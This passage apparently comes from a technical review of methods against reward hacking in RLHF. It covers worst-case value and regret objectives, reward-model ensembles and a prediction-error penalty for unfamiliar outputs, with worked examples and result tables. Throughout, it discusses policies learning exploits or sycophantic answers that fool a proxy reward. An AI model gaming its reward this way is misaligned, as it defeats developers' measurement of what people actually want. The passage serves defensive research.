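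Using a narrower set of plausible rewards can make the method less cautious. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In the pandemic task, this version scored −9.90, compared with −11.01 for the general method and −12.01 for the base policy. Its advantage shrank when they evaluated it on worst-case rewards that included features missing from the proxy, while the general method's results barely changed.

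### Regret instead of value

Under the second of the two rewards above, always giving the third answer would earn 4.85, while the cautious policy earns 0.81. This gap illustrates the usual objection to worst-case training, which is that it protects against loss by giving up gains that may be real. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) respond by having the adversary maximise the policy's regret instead of minimising its reward. Regret is how much less the policy earns than the best policy would under the same reward.

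For the two rewards in the example, the cautious policy has a regret of 0.19 if the third answer is an exploit and 4.04 if it is excellent. Minimising the larger regret means giving the third answer 69% of the time, which makes both regrets 1.38. The resulting policy earns 3.47 if the answer is excellent but −0.38 if it is an exploit. Minimising regret produces a less cautious policy because missed opportunities count as losses, and for the same reason it allows more reward hacking.

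Wang and colleagues define their set with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become another. They apply it to distributions over rewards, since users differ in what they like. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each answer, so for each prompt the set reduces to all lists of scores whose absolute differences from U add up to at most a budget δ.

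If the objective is worst-case value, the adversary spends its whole budget δ on lowering the score of the policy's most common answer. The objective becomes E[U] − δ·(highest probability), which rewards spreading probability out, regardless of how that affects the ranking of answers. If the objective is worst-case regret, the adversary instead raises the score of an answer that the policy neglects, the one with the largest U − δπ, so only answers with fairly high scores are worth hedging against. For example, with two answers that score 1 and 0 and a budget of 2, the best policy for worst-case value gives each answer half the time, while the best policy for regret gives the better one 75% of the time.

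Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks the answers in the same order as the proxy, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy. The exploit breaks this condition. The table shows both policies for the three-answer example with a budget of 3.

| Objective | Good | Third answer | E[V] if the third answer is worth −1 | E[V] if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
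| Worst-case value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.67 | 2.67 |

With the exploit present, the regret policy's true reward is below zero at every budget. Neither objective uses base probabilities, so neither accounts for the exploit being rare. With a very large budget, both give every possible answer equal probability, which for real text would mean mostly gibberish.

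In practice, training can't list every possible answer, so Wang and colleagues start from a trained model and add a bonus to the scores of its sampled outputs before running GRPO. The bonus is largest for outputs that score highly but are improbable compared with the rest of their group. This discourages the policy from concentrating on one output, much as the methods for variety do, but it would also favour a rare exploit whenever one appeared in the group. The final version spreads the bonus over several outputs and increases the budget as the policy moves away from the base policy.

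The experiments used a small reward model (the proxy) to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a larger reward model (the gold model) to score it. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured as the improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
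|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Regret, bonus to one output | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The full regret method did best. Worst-case value did worse than ordinary PPO, as predicted by the theory that value objectives are too conservative. The simpler regret method also did worse than PPO and GRPO, so the full method's advantage depends on its two refinements as well as on regret. Gold reward could still decline if training went far enough, so practitioners still need to know when to stop.

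Differences in method may explain why ensembles did poorly here but matched or beat single reward models in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Coste and colleagues compared gold reward after a fixed amount of training, by which point optimising against a single reward model can already have lowered it, while this table compares peaks. Training here also had no KL penalty, which their ensembles needed with PPO.

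### Lower scores for unfamiliar outputs

Another response to the charge of timidity is to apply caution to individual outputs instead of the whole policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for best-of-N sampling. Yu, Wu and Block argue that limits on distance from the base policy penalise all unusual outputs alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them.

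Their method borrows from curiosity, a technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations where a second network predicts badly. Here a small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary outputs from the base policy. Its squared prediction error should be small for outputs like those and larger for unfamiliar ones. Best-of-N then picks the output with the highest value of

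U − λ·(prediction error).

In the three-answer example, this works if the exploit's penalty is more than 2 points larger than the good answer's. An excellent but unfamiliar answer would be penalised as much as the exploit.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, but also tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and general reasoning (BigBench-Hard). The table shows accuracy at the best N and, after the slash, at N = 512.

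| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses from searching harder. But on the two less familiar benchmarks, the best choice was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer. This is good evidence against using this reward model on those tasks, but weaker evidence that the penalty finds the model's specific errors. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. Yu and colleagues describe one case in which the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place.

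A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but selected worse answers, because it also predicted unfamiliar outputs well. Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor was trained to reproduce the reward model's representations, and at most 74.9% when it was trained to reproduce the output of a random network.

The penalty doesn't protect against errors that are already common. A predictor trained on many sycophantic answers has no reason to penalise them.

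### When a cautious score is a new reward

Some of these methods change the reward rather than the objective. The minimum over an ensemble gives each output a fixed score, as does U minus a prediction error, and a developer could use either score in place of U in any training algorithm. Both are new proxy rewards with their own errors, which may be why Coste and colleagues' ensembles still needed a KL penalty under PPO. If developers trained on the second score, a policy could learn to produce bad answers on which the predictor has low error. The policy can't learn this when the score is used only to select among finished samples.

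The corrections for correlation and regret depend on the policy's current probabilities, so they change during training and aren't equivalent to a fixed reward. Like a KL penalty, they add no information about what people want. That information comes from how the settings are chosen. Wang and colleagues estimated their initial budget by scoring a pilot sample with a stronger gold reward model, then tuned the other settings on validation prompts scored by a stronger model. Liu and colleagues propose estimating r from a sample labelled with the true reward, but a small sample may contain no exploit.

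Worst-case training can also help designers find what to fix in the reward. Liu and colleagues let the adversary in the pandemic task use political cost, which the proxy omits. The worst-case reward for ORPO's policy then gave political cost a large weight, while the worst-case reward for the general max-min policy gave it none. The first result would give a designer a reason to add political cost to the proxy.
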